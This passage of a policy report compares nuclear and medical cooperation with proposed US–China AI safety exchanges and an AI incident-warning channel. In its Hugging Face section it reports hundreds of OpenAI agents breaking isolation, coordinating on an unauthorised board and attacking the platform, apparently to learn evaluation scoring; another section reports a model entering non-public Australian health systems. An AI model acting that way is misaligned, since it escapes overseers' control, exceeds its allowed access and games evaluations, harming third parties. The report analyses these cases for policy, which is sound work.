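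Keeping track of uranium and plutonium was much harder. Soviet plants had relied on guards, closed cities and fear of the police, and many had no precise measured inventory, so a worker could have stolen small amounts without anyone noticing. A modern accounting system needs instruments suited to the material in each building, and staff who can tell a measurement error from a theft. Setting one up required Russian engineers' knowledge of the buildings and American engineers' knowledge of the instruments.

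Hecker visited the two main Russian weapons laboratories in 1992, and their scientists began to work directly with American ones. Some of them already knew each other from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which each country measured one of the other's nuclear tests. The two groups started with basic physics, including experiments that used explosives to create intense magnetic fields. Hecker considers this the best way to begin because scientists can build trust by working on a shared problem before they discuss anything sensitive. The Stanley Center's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation* describes how Americans and Russians set up modern security and accounting systems for nuclear material over the following two decades.

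Trust was one reason for the cooperation, and money was another. Russia's nuclear complex was desperately short of funds in the 1990s and the United States was paying, which gave Russian directors a strong motive to let Americans into their sites. The two sides were also roughly equal in weapons expertise. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, so neither had to worry much that the other would learn how to build a modern warhead. Russia ended most of the joint security work in late 2014, after it had annexed Crimea and no longer needed the money.

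### The Chinese laboratories and the Cox Report

China had conducted only about 45 tests when it stopped in 1996, and it had more to learn from the United States than Russia did. Chinese weapons scientists began visiting American laboratories in the late 1970s, and their hosts concluded that China's weapons were reliable but not especially safe. The weapons apparently lacked one-point safety, which prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the explosive around the core goes off by accident at a single point. China relied on careful handling instead.

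In 1994 Hecker proposed a programme with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. It would start with basic science and the security of nuclear materials, and also cover weapons safety, in which the Chinese had shown particular interest. The State Department approved only work on nonproliferation and safeguarding materials. Officials from six agencies oversaw the programme because Washington worried about Chinese espionage and China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

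The narrower programme gave the Chinese academy little that it wanted. Its scientists later told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting materials and related matters. The programme's main achievement was a week-long demonstration in June 1998 at a civilian institute in Beijing, where American and Chinese specialists showed Chinese officials how to combine locks, sensors and measuring instruments into one system.

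The same year, a committee of the House of Representatives led by the Republican Christopher Cox began investigating the transfer of American missile and space technology to China, then extended its inquiry to spying at the weapons laboratories. In a classified report in January 1999, the committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. The New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos in March, and the government fired a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee. He later pleaded guilty to mishandling restricted information, but prosecutors never charged him with passing it to China.

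The exchange between the weapons laboratories ended. American officials and members of Congress discouraged further contact, and the Chinese government cut off all contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years.

A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage in 1999 and found that China had obtained classified warhead information through espionage, which had probably sped up parts of its programme. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also recommended a separate review of contacts between the laboratories, noting that such contacts could benefit safety and nonproliferation. Hecker says that the government ignored this advice.

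None of this shows that the official exchanges leaked warhead designs. Hecker has an obvious interest in defending a programme he helped to create, but his account also contains his critics' best argument. He believes the Chinese visitors cared less about particular secrets than about how American laboratories trained people, ran experiments and checked computer models. China later rebuilt its weapons academy along similar lines, with help from scientists who had trained in the West. Joint work on safety can also pass on this kind of knowledge, which no classification rule covers. In October 1994, the academy's scientists were testing a design for a new generation of warheads at Lop Nur while Hecker's group was visiting the academy to discuss cooperation.

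From late 2003 both sides tried to resume the exchange. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's nuclear weapons research, wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both countries. The American official responsible could get agreement on "legal" but not on "mutually beneficial". The wording mattered personally to Qian because the Cox Report had led many Chinese people, including the scientists' own families and friends, to believe that the country's weapons pioneers had merely copied stolen designs.

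Civilian laboratories did resume work together. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American and Chinese specialists improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material. The two countries also created a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing, which opened in 2016. Hecker thinks China's weapons sites benefited indirectly, because the civilian institute passed on what it had learned. The Americans couldn't check this without direct contact.

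Universities and nonprofit groups continued to cooperate on a smaller scale. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes Stanford University's work with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020, which included protection against terrorism. Experts from both countries met again at the training centre in July 2026. However, NTI (2026), a nonprofit that helped organise the meeting, says strategic competition has derailed official engagement on nuclear security.

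The Chinese case supports Ding's point about trust, but trust was not the only issue. Distrust in Washington narrowed the programme before the Cox Report ended it. China's smaller store of test data also gave American officials a reason for caution that they did not have with Russia. A state may refuse to share a complex safety technique even with a rival it considers honest, because the rival has more to gain.

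### Polio and smallpox

In medicine, a laboratory can sometimes avoid some of these problems by giving away the finished product. In the mid-1950s the American virologist Albert Sabin developed an oral polio vaccine from weakened strains of the virus. He couldn't easily hold a large trial in the United States because millions of children there had already received Jonas Salk's injected vaccine. In 1956 Soviet virologists visited American laboratories and Sabin visited the Soviet Union. He later sent the Soviet virologists his strains.

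A competent laboratory can grow more of a live vaccine strain from a sample, so sharing the strain also shares much of the know-how needed to make the vaccine. The Soviet Union had such laboratories, and Mikhail Chumakov's institute in Moscow was soon producing vaccine in bulk. More than 10 million people received it in 1959, and the Soviet total passed 70 million by the end of 1960. Reported polio fell from more than 10 cases per 100,000 people in 1958 to fewer than one in 1963.

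The United States also benefited from the Soviet trial results, because it could not have run a trial on tens of millions of people itself at the time. Some American scientists distrusted the Soviet figures, so the WHO sent Dorothy Horstmann, a virologist at Yale, to examine the trials in 1959. Her favourable report helped persuade American regulators to license Sabin's strains in 1961 and 1962.

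The campaign against smallpox was larger. In 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that the WHO eradicate the disease, and over the next two decades his country donated more than 1.4 billion doses of vaccine. An American, Donald Henderson, led the WHO's intensified campaign from 1967, when smallpox was still infecting at least 10 million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

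Simple techniques spread more easily than complex ones here too. Vaccinators used a needle that held a drop of vaccine between two prongs, and a villager could learn to use it within minutes. Freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat was difficult to make, and many countries' early batches were too weak. The WHO wrote a manual for producers, but it also sent them experts and had laboratories in Canada and the Netherlands test their vaccine.

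While Soviet doctors helped to eradicate smallpox, the Soviet military was making it into a weapon. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said that the military used a strain collected in India in 1967 and stockpiled tonnes of the virus. In 1971 an outbreak in the Soviet port of Aralsk, which the Soviet government did not report to the WHO, infected ten people and killed three. A Soviet general later attributed it to a weapons test.

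The campaign was still well worth doing, since smallpox had been killing about two million people a year. But it also made the Soviet weapon more dangerous, because countries stopped vaccinating once the disease was gone. Sharing a safety technique is therefore poor evidence that a government has stopped dangerous work on the same subject. The vaccine exchanges did not depend on a promise to stop such work, because each side could test the vaccine it received.

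### Which AI safety methods need shared engineers

Ding's finding suggests sorting AI safety methods by how much of each can be written down. The sorting below is a judgement based on how the methods work, since no government has tried to transfer most of them to a rival.

| Method | What a document can carry | What probably needs engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for isolating a test machine | Nearly everything | Very little |
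| Training on human feedback (RLHF) | The recipe, code and instructions for people who rank answers | Repairing a very large training run that goes wrong |
| Probes that read a model's internals | The method and an example on an open-weight model | Fitting them to a closed model |
| A live monitor for dangerous use | The general design | Connecting it to the rival's service and reducing false alarms |
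| A lock on model weights | The idea | Secure chips, and procedures for holding the keys |

The technique in the first row resembles the needle, because a developer in Shanghai can read the British institute's advice to watch each test as it runs and follow it the next day. RLHF is more complicated, but Ouyang and colleagues' paper gave competent developers enough to start with, much as Sabin's strains gave Soviet virologists a start.

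A rival may be able to use probes with only published code, or it may need direct help. Researchers can publish code that works on an open-weight model, and the rival's staff can run it without meeting the researchers. But the rival then has to train new probes on its own models, and if those probes perform badly, it may not know why. An experienced engineer might find the fault in an afternoon, but would need access to the internals of a model that the rival keeps secret.

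Installing a live monitor for a rival would reveal sensitive information to both sides. The visiting engineer would have to learn how the host's computers handle millions of requests, which is commercially valuable information. The host would learn how the visitor's own monitor works and perhaps how to evade it. American engineers might also need an export licence to explain unpublished details to Chinese colleagues.

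The 1998 demonstration in Beijing suggests a compromise. The specialists worked at a civilian institute and built an example that other sites could copy. American and Chinese engineers could build a monitor together around an open-weight model at a university, then each adapt it at home. They would exchange tacit knowledge about monitors without entering each other's most sensitive laboratories. As with China's nuclear programme, the weakness would be that neither side could see whether the other had used the result where it mattered most.

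Ding connects his findings to proposals for permissive action links for AI. One version would encrypt a model's weights so that they run only on approved chips after several people have entered their keys. As in 1962, one government could explain the idea to another in a speech. But a Chinese developer would hesitate to use an American-made lock for the same reason that Pakistan did. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chip maker Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chips could be tracked or switched off remotely. Nvidia denied that they could.

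Such a lock could stop a thief from running a stolen model, but it could not stop an authorised user's agents from misbehaving, as they did in the British tests of July 2026.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Software is easier to copy than a warhead component. A developer can publish a working safety tool that anyone can run, with thousands of small fixes that a written description would leave out. A capable coding model can also help the recipient fill in missing steps. More AI safety methods may therefore belong with the simple devices than the nuclear record suggests.

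However, a permissive action link (PAL) does not make a bomb more powerful, whereas some AI safety methods make a model more useful. The nuclear cases therefore understate the danger that sharing a safety method will strengthen a rival. The exception is Hecker's account of Chinese scientists learning how to run a laboratory. AI engineers who spent a year with a rival would probably pass on similar lessons about how to train models.

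It is also harder to tell whether an AI safety technique works. An engineer can check that a lock stays closed without the code, and Soviet doctors could count polio cases. No comparable proof exists for AI safety methods on more powerful systems, as the British institute told the prime minister. Even a rival that trusts the sender completely may reasonably doubt that such a method is worth using.

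Hatz lists further differences that critics raise, including AI's fast and uncertain development, disagreement about its risks, and the large role of organisations outside government. The last difference may matter most for exchanges of engineers. Hecker and his Chinese and Russian counterparts worked for state laboratories and needed only their governments' approval. Most engineers who know how to run a monitor on a leading AI model work for companies, which would have to lend them to a competitor.

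## Warning another state of an accident

A warning is easier to send abroad than a technique because it doesn't require engineers to visit and often fits on a page. But governments have often warned each other late or not at all. Warning another state means admitting a failure, and the recipient may not believe the failure was an accident.

### Six parts of a warning system

States that promise to warn each other have six things to settle:

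- the notification threshold, the agreed level of seriousness at which one state must warn another;
- the sender, who has to know about the incident and have authority to report it abroad;
- the channel, including who is on duty at the other end;
- the content of the message;
- the deadline;
- the expected response, such as an acknowledgement or a promise not to retaliate while the facts are unclear.

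The threshold for a warning is usually the hardest term to agree on. 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, cites two counts of AI incidents. Stanford University's AI Index recorded 362 in 2025, while CLTR, a British think tank, recorded 306 cases of AI systems escaping control in July 2026 alone. The counts probably differ partly because the organisations define incidents differently. If every case on CLTR's list had required a warning, governments would have exchanged about ten warnings a day that month and might soon have stopped reading them. A threshold that required deaths would have excluded nearly all of these cases.

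### The hotline and the 1971 agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a message between Moscow and Washington could take half a day to arrive and be understood. The next year, the two governments opened a direct line that carried typed text, which leaves less room for mistranslation than a phone call. In June 1967, during the Arab–Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. Washington used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship, not to join the war.

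On 30 September 1971 the two countries signed an agreement that made some warnings compulsory. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and to try to make its own weapon harmless. Each also promised to report unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems and signs of interference with them. These duties applied only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war, and the state with the information decided alone whether it could. Each side also had to announce in advance any missile launch that would go beyond its own territory towards the other, a duty that left less to judgement.

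The states' discretion mattered in practice. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the American warning system and made it show a large Soviet attack. Washington did not warn Moscow, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent President Carter a message of concern after the story reached the press. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, and the incident became public only in the 1990s. Neither government clearly broke the agreement by staying silent, because each could say that it had recognised the error before any risk of war arose. But each withheld information about its own warning system that the other would have wanted.

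Moscow was more open in October 1986, when an explosion and fire crippled a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles off Bermuda. It told Washington within about a day and said there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. If that assurance was true, the 1971 agreement may not have required Moscow to send the message.

### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In 1987 the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988. Staff work around the clock and exchange notices in fixed formats, so the recipient knows where to look for each fact. Another agreement in 1988 required at least 24 hours' notice of any long-range ballistic missile test. The centres also handled notices under later arms treaties, including more than 25,000 under New START before Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Russia said it would continue to announce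 missile launches.

States gave these routine notices much more reliably than they gave accident warnings. A missile test has a date and a place, so officials do not have to decide whether it is serious enough to report. The other side's radar will probably detect the launch anyway, so failing to give notice would be embarrassing.

Even a correct notice can fail to reach the people who need it within the receiving government. Norway told Russia weeks in advance that it would launch a research rocket to study the northern lights. When the rocket flew on 25 January 1995, the Russian radar crews had not received the notice. They reported a possible missile, and officers brought President Yeltsin the briefcase from which he could order a nuclear attack.

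In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents, which resemble AI incidents more closely than a missile launch does. The Obama administration used this channel in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. A channel often used for accusations like this one may be less useful for admitting an accident.

### The convention after Chernobyl

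The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. Staff at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected the fallout on the morning of 28 April, and the Soviet government made a short public statement that evening, nearly three days after the explosion. Governments then negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which they adopted in September and which came into force in October.

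The convention applies when an accident has released radioactive material, or is likely to, and enough of it may cross a border to matter for another country's safety. The state where the accident happened must notify affected states "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then add what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and the protective measures it is taking. It must also answer affected states' questions promptly. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons remains voluntary.

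Compliance is hard to judge because few accidents since 1986 have clearly crossed the threshold. Japan reported the Fukushima disaster of March 2011 to the IAEA as it developed. But in April the plant's operator released more than 10,000 tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the sea, and South Korea complained that it had not received proper warning. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur in nature. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, probably to the Mayak nuclear complex, but Russia denied any accident there. European levels were too low to endanger health, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to report even if Mayak was the source.

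Other countries found out about the radiation releases of 1986 and 2017 because radioactive material drifts across borders and can be identified with detectors. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign computer also leaves traces, but they may look exactly like a human hacker's.

### Outbreak reporting after SARS

The first cases of SARS, a severe lung disease, appeared in the Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. China reported an outbreak to the WHO on 11 February 2003, and in April a military doctor revealed that officials were still hiding cases in Beijing. The disease killed 774 people worldwide. China had not broken the international rules of the time, which required reports only of cholera, plague and yellow fever.

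The WHO's members replaced that list in 2005 with rules that can cover an unknown disease. A country must assess an urgent event within 48 hours by asking four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Each government keeps an office that the WHO can reach at any time. The WHO may also act on news reports and other unofficial sources. If it asks a government to verify a report, the government must give at least a first reply within 24 hours.

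That last rule mattered at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China found a statement about cases of pneumonia on the city of Wuhan's website. The WHO asked for details on 1 January, and China replied on 3 January, later than the rules allow. A team in Shanghai published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January without official permission, and the authorities closed its laboratory the next day. China confirmed on 20 January that the disease was spreading between people. The reform had helped the WHO learn of an outbreak without waiting for a government report, but it could not make a government share everything it knew.

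Reporting honestly can also harm the state that does it. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of COVID-19 on 24 November 2021, and within two days Britain, the EU and the United States had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa. A government that expects such restrictions has a reason to delay reporting. If a state reports an AI accident, other countries might similarly ban its companies' models.

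| Part | US–Soviet agreement (1971) | Nuclear accident convention (1986) | Health regulations (2005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Nuclear incident that could lead to war | Release that may cross a border and matter for safety | Two of four questions answered yes |
| Sender | Government that has the information | State where the accident happened | National office on permanent duty |
| Channel | Mainly the hotline | Direct, or through the IAEA | WHO |
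| Content | Largely unspecified | Detailed list | Available public health information |
| Deadline | Immediately | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after assessment |
| Expected response | Owner makes its weapon harmless | State answers affected states' questions | WHO assesses and advises |

### When China did not answer

The United States and China agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders in 1998 and another between their defence ministries in 2008, but American officials have struggled to get an answer in a crisis. American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, killing three people, and President Clinton could not get President Jiang Zemin to take his call for about a week. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, and Chinese officials did not return American calls for hours. In February 2023 the defence secretary,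 Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart immediately after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, and Beijing refused. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated President Biden's Asia policy, said in 2021 that American calls on the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room.

Analysts give several explanations. Chinese officials rarely have authority to discuss a crisis before the leadership has chosen a position, and refusing a call can be a way to show anger. Some in Beijing also think that crisis lines encourage the United States to take more risks with its ships and planes near China. Stafford and colleagues modelled the same effect, called risk compensation, for safety technology.

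None of these cases involved a duty to answer, and China has sometimes communicated well. In October 2020 the top American general, Mark Milley, called his Chinese counterpart to assure him that the United States was not about to attack, and the two spoke again in January 2021. In September 2024 China sent the Pentagon a routine written notice, which required no discussion, before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific. A written message to an office with permanent staff therefore seems more likely to work as a warning of an AI accident than a telephone call to a senior leader.

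### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed the previous November. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting. In November 2024 the two presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their governments held no second round of talks before Biden left office.

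Accounts differ on whether the United States and China agreed to new talks on AI safety when President Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that they did. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that they only discussed the idea and did not formalise it. Former American officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials have presumably noticed this too, which gives them a reason to send people who reveal little.

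The agreement took shape on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry counted that week's exchange as the first AI dialogue and treated it as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That arrangement gives the dialogue regular attention from senior officials, but a trade dispute could interrupt it.

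Relations were poor at the time. On 8 September three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of malicious campaigns to copy American models, probably with their government's knowledge, which China denied. Trump also had little interest in new rules. Before meeting Xi, he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026).

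A near miss may have added urgency. 虎嗅网, retelling a CNN report of 18 September, said that in spring 2026 an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Special forces were preparing to board it when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. 虎嗅网 suggests that the story led to the agreement, but the only evidence is that the talks began two days after the story appeared, and neither government has connected the two.

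Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Both governments then announced an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ slightly. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and China expected it "in November 2026". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese announcement kept the term "AI".

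*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the same visit produced a promise to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. If a military system caused the next error about a Chinese ship, officials would need to know which of the two channels to use.

### The Shenzhen summit

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan. He said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that they had also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The exchange of testing practices was still only a plan, and China's public summary of the agreement did not mention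 it. It would fit what Bucknall and colleagues considered the safest subject for rivals to cooperate on, provided the two sides shared procedures and not the tests themselves.

The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), quotes Xi calling for more communication and coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. It mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. Trump said they had agreed that some minimal safeguards would be good but had not discussed what these should be, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026).

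Bessent reported a more specific result the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI and that no major operation should start without them. Such an agreement would be much broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but the Chinese account contains only the general phrase about human control. Even as Bessent described it, the agreement concerns how each side uses AI, so it would not require either to report an accident.

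It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reported that China's foreign ministry declined on 8 October to give a date or say who would attend, and referred the question to the "competent department". By 17 November the governments had not announced a separate date. They could count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue. But no public account up to 5 December describes a separate session, an exchange of testing practices or a message sent through the channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

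### What the two governments have left open

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify, or what should happen after an alert. Bessent promised "swift" notification but gave no deadline. The public statements also don't specify what a message would contain.

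The two American descriptions of the threshold differ. In September Bessent spoke of incidents that could threaten national security, and in November of serious incidents involving either country's models. The second wording is broader, because a model can do serious damage abroad without threatening national security. 虎嗅网 reported that the main disagreement is over who decides whether a threat is serious, and that China wants equal terms and no unilateral definition. The 1971 agreement let each side decide for itself, which made it easy to sign but also easy to avoid using. A fixed list of questions, like the WHO's four, would give states less room to avoid sending a warning. For AI, the questions could be whether a model acted outside its operator's control, whether it reached a computer in another country and whether it is still running. A state would have to send a warning if two of the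 answers were yes.

The lack of anyone able to send a warning would be harder to fix. Companies operate nearly all the leading models, and Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore quoted by Lim and Kok, pointed out that the plan does not involve those companies. The American government cannot warn other states about an accident it has not heard about. A developer could meet every deadline in the California and New York laws and still report too late for a swift international warning, and China's two-day rule on software flaws may not cover a misbehaving AI agent.

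Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful. He argues that the channel depends only on both sides accepting that they share vulnerabilities, not on strategic trust. The Washington–Moscow centres support his argument, since they opened while each side still aimed thousands of warheads at the other. But from the start, those centres had formats, staff and a list of events to report.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

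In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers around the world publish AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026).

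If the channel had existed then, any warning would have come from the United States, because the models were American. Under the September wording, officials could have decided that an attack by one American company's software on another American company was a domestic matter. The attack would probably have qualified under the November wording, because hundreds of agents had escaped their developer's control together. China also had a direct interest, because leading Chinese developers publish their models on Hugging Face and would want to know whether anyone had altered their files.

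Without a warning, a Chinese developer might have seen only that many coordinated intruders were attacking a platform that distributes Chinese models, and that the traffic came from an American AI company's machines. The developer could plausibly have suspected sabotage, because American officials regard those models as a strategic problem. The number of agents would have made sabotage seem more likely, because a human group of that size would need an organisation behind it.

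A useful notice would have included the time of the break-in, the network addresses the agents used, the files they had reached, and whether the agents had stopped. Chinese developers could then have compared the addresses with their own records. OpenAI's lawyers might have objected to putting such detail in writing. California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times (November 2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

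### The Australian health statistics

In the other incident, in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records, EconoTimes reported.

The US–China channel would not have covered this, because neither the model nor the victim was Chinese. Australia needed a warning from OpenAI or the American government, and as a close ally it would probably have believed one. A channel between two rivals leaves out other countries. The nuclear convention avoids this problem by requiring a state to warn whichever countries may be affected.

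| Part | Hugging Face | Australian health statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Unclear under the September wording, probably met under the November one | Possibly serious, but outside a US–China channel |
| Sender | US government, after OpenAI reported to it | OpenAI or the US government |
| Recipient | China, for developers with models on the platform | Australia |
| Most useful content | Addresses used, files reached, whether the agents had stopped | Systems entered, data seen, whether access had ended |
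| Likely misreading | Sabotage of Chinese models | Spying |

If the same model had entered a Chinese health database, the intrusion would have been much harder to recognize as an accident. Governments know that rivals collect medical data. In 2019, American prosecutors charged a Chinese hacker over a break-in at the health insurer Anthem that exposed records of nearly 79 million people. A Chinese investigator who traced an intruder to an American AI company would reasonably suspect an intelligence agency. An American message saying that a test had gone wrong might sound like an excuse, because the United States would say the same if it had been spying.

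### How much a notice can change

Suppose Chinese investigators find an American model in a government database and put the chance that it got there by accident at 30%. They believe Washington would report 60% of real accidents in time and falsely claim an accident after 10% of deliberate intrusions. If a notice arrives, their estimate rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.07) = 72%. If none arrives, it falls to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.63) = 16%.

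These figures are invented, but they illustrate a danger of announcing a channel before it works. Once a rival expects warnings, silence suggests that an intrusion was deliberate, even when the sender has not found the accident yet. A channel therefore increases the need for developers to detect and report accidents quickly. The notice also has to be hard to abuse. If Washington falsely claimed an accident after half of its deliberate intrusions, a notice would raise the estimated chance of an accident only from 30% to 34%.

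In an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche also warned that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common idea of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The recipient needs time to investigate before its leaders act. Officials could agree in advance that the recipient will acknowledge a notice within, say, an hour, and that the sender will stop the model and answer questions while the recipient checks its records. Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline tested it every hour by sending each other literary passages and other harmless texts. A similar daily test between Washington and Beijing would show whether anyone was at the other end before either side had an accident to report.

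## Checking a rival's result without seeing its secrets

A state has little reason to believe a rival's message that an intrusion was an accident if it cannot check it, and the same applies to a rival's claim that its AI model is safe. Suppose a Chinese developer announces that its new model refuses to help with biological weapons. An American official would want to know whether the company tested the same model it sells, which questions it asked, and whether it had trained the model on them beforehand. The simplest check would be to rerun the test with the company's weights and questions. But anyone with the weights can copy the model, and the questions could reveal what Chinese weapons experts know. If the Americans supplied their own questions, those could reveal what American experts know.

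Nuclear rivals had this problem with bombs. Each wanted to measure the other's explosions and warheads, and neither would show how its weapons worked.

### A limit that nobody could measure exactly

In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. From 1976 both countries said they were observing it, but the US Senate did not approve it until 1990. In the meantime the two countries argued over whether Soviet tests broke the limit. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reconstructs the dispute.

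American experts estimated the yield of a Soviet nuclear test (the energy it released) from the waves it sent through the Earth, using a formula that relied heavily on tests in Nevada. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and weakens the waves, so a Soviet test in Kazakhstan looked bigger than a Nevada test of the same yield. When the Americans applied the formula to one of their own tests in Alaska, which had a yield of 80 kilotons, they got 300 kilotons.

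Even after correcting for the rock, officials put the uncertainty at a factor of two. If a country tested at 150 kilotons many times, 95% of the readings would fall between 75 and 300. Defence officials gave Congress a misleading account when they said that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. A 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of giving a reading of 150 or below. The physicist Frederick Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, added that two such tests would both appear legal only once in 1,600 times.

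Combining several kinds of wave reduces random error. If each of *n* independent methods is accurate to a factor of 2, their average is accurate to a factor of 2 raised to the power 1/√*n*, which is about 1.6 for two methods and 1.5 for three. Averaging does not remove an error that all the methods share. In 1977 an American scientific panel agreed that the formula needed correcting for the rock, but it chose only about half the correction that the data suggested, so as not to underestimate Soviet tests. The United States then accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations for most of the 1980s, although with the best available correction all the Soviet readings were consistent with tests at or below the limit.

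A few Soviet tests of known yield would have shown how large the correction should be. The treaty provided for sharing such data, but only after ratification, and senators were reluctant to ratify because the measurements were not accurate enough.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1984 President Reagan proposed measuring yields at the test site with a method called CORRTEX. Workers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments on the surface record how quickly it shortens, which indicates the size of the explosion. The administration said CORRTEX was accurate to a factor of 1.3, although a one-metre error in the distance to the bomb could change the estimate by about 50 kilotons. Moscow preferred to estimate yields from seismic waves.

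In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try both methods on explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. Participants later described the work in Los Alamos Science's *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996). It went in five steps:

1. In January 1988 specialists visited each other's test sites. Twenty Americans went to Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, where no American had been before.
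2. Laboratories in both countries measured how shock waves travel through rock from the sites. In July they compared their results, which agreed closely.
3. On 17 August the United States set off a bomb in Nevada, with both countries' cables in the ground.
4. On 14 September the Soviet Union did the same at Semipalatinsk.
5. After each test the teams exchanged their data and compared the yields.

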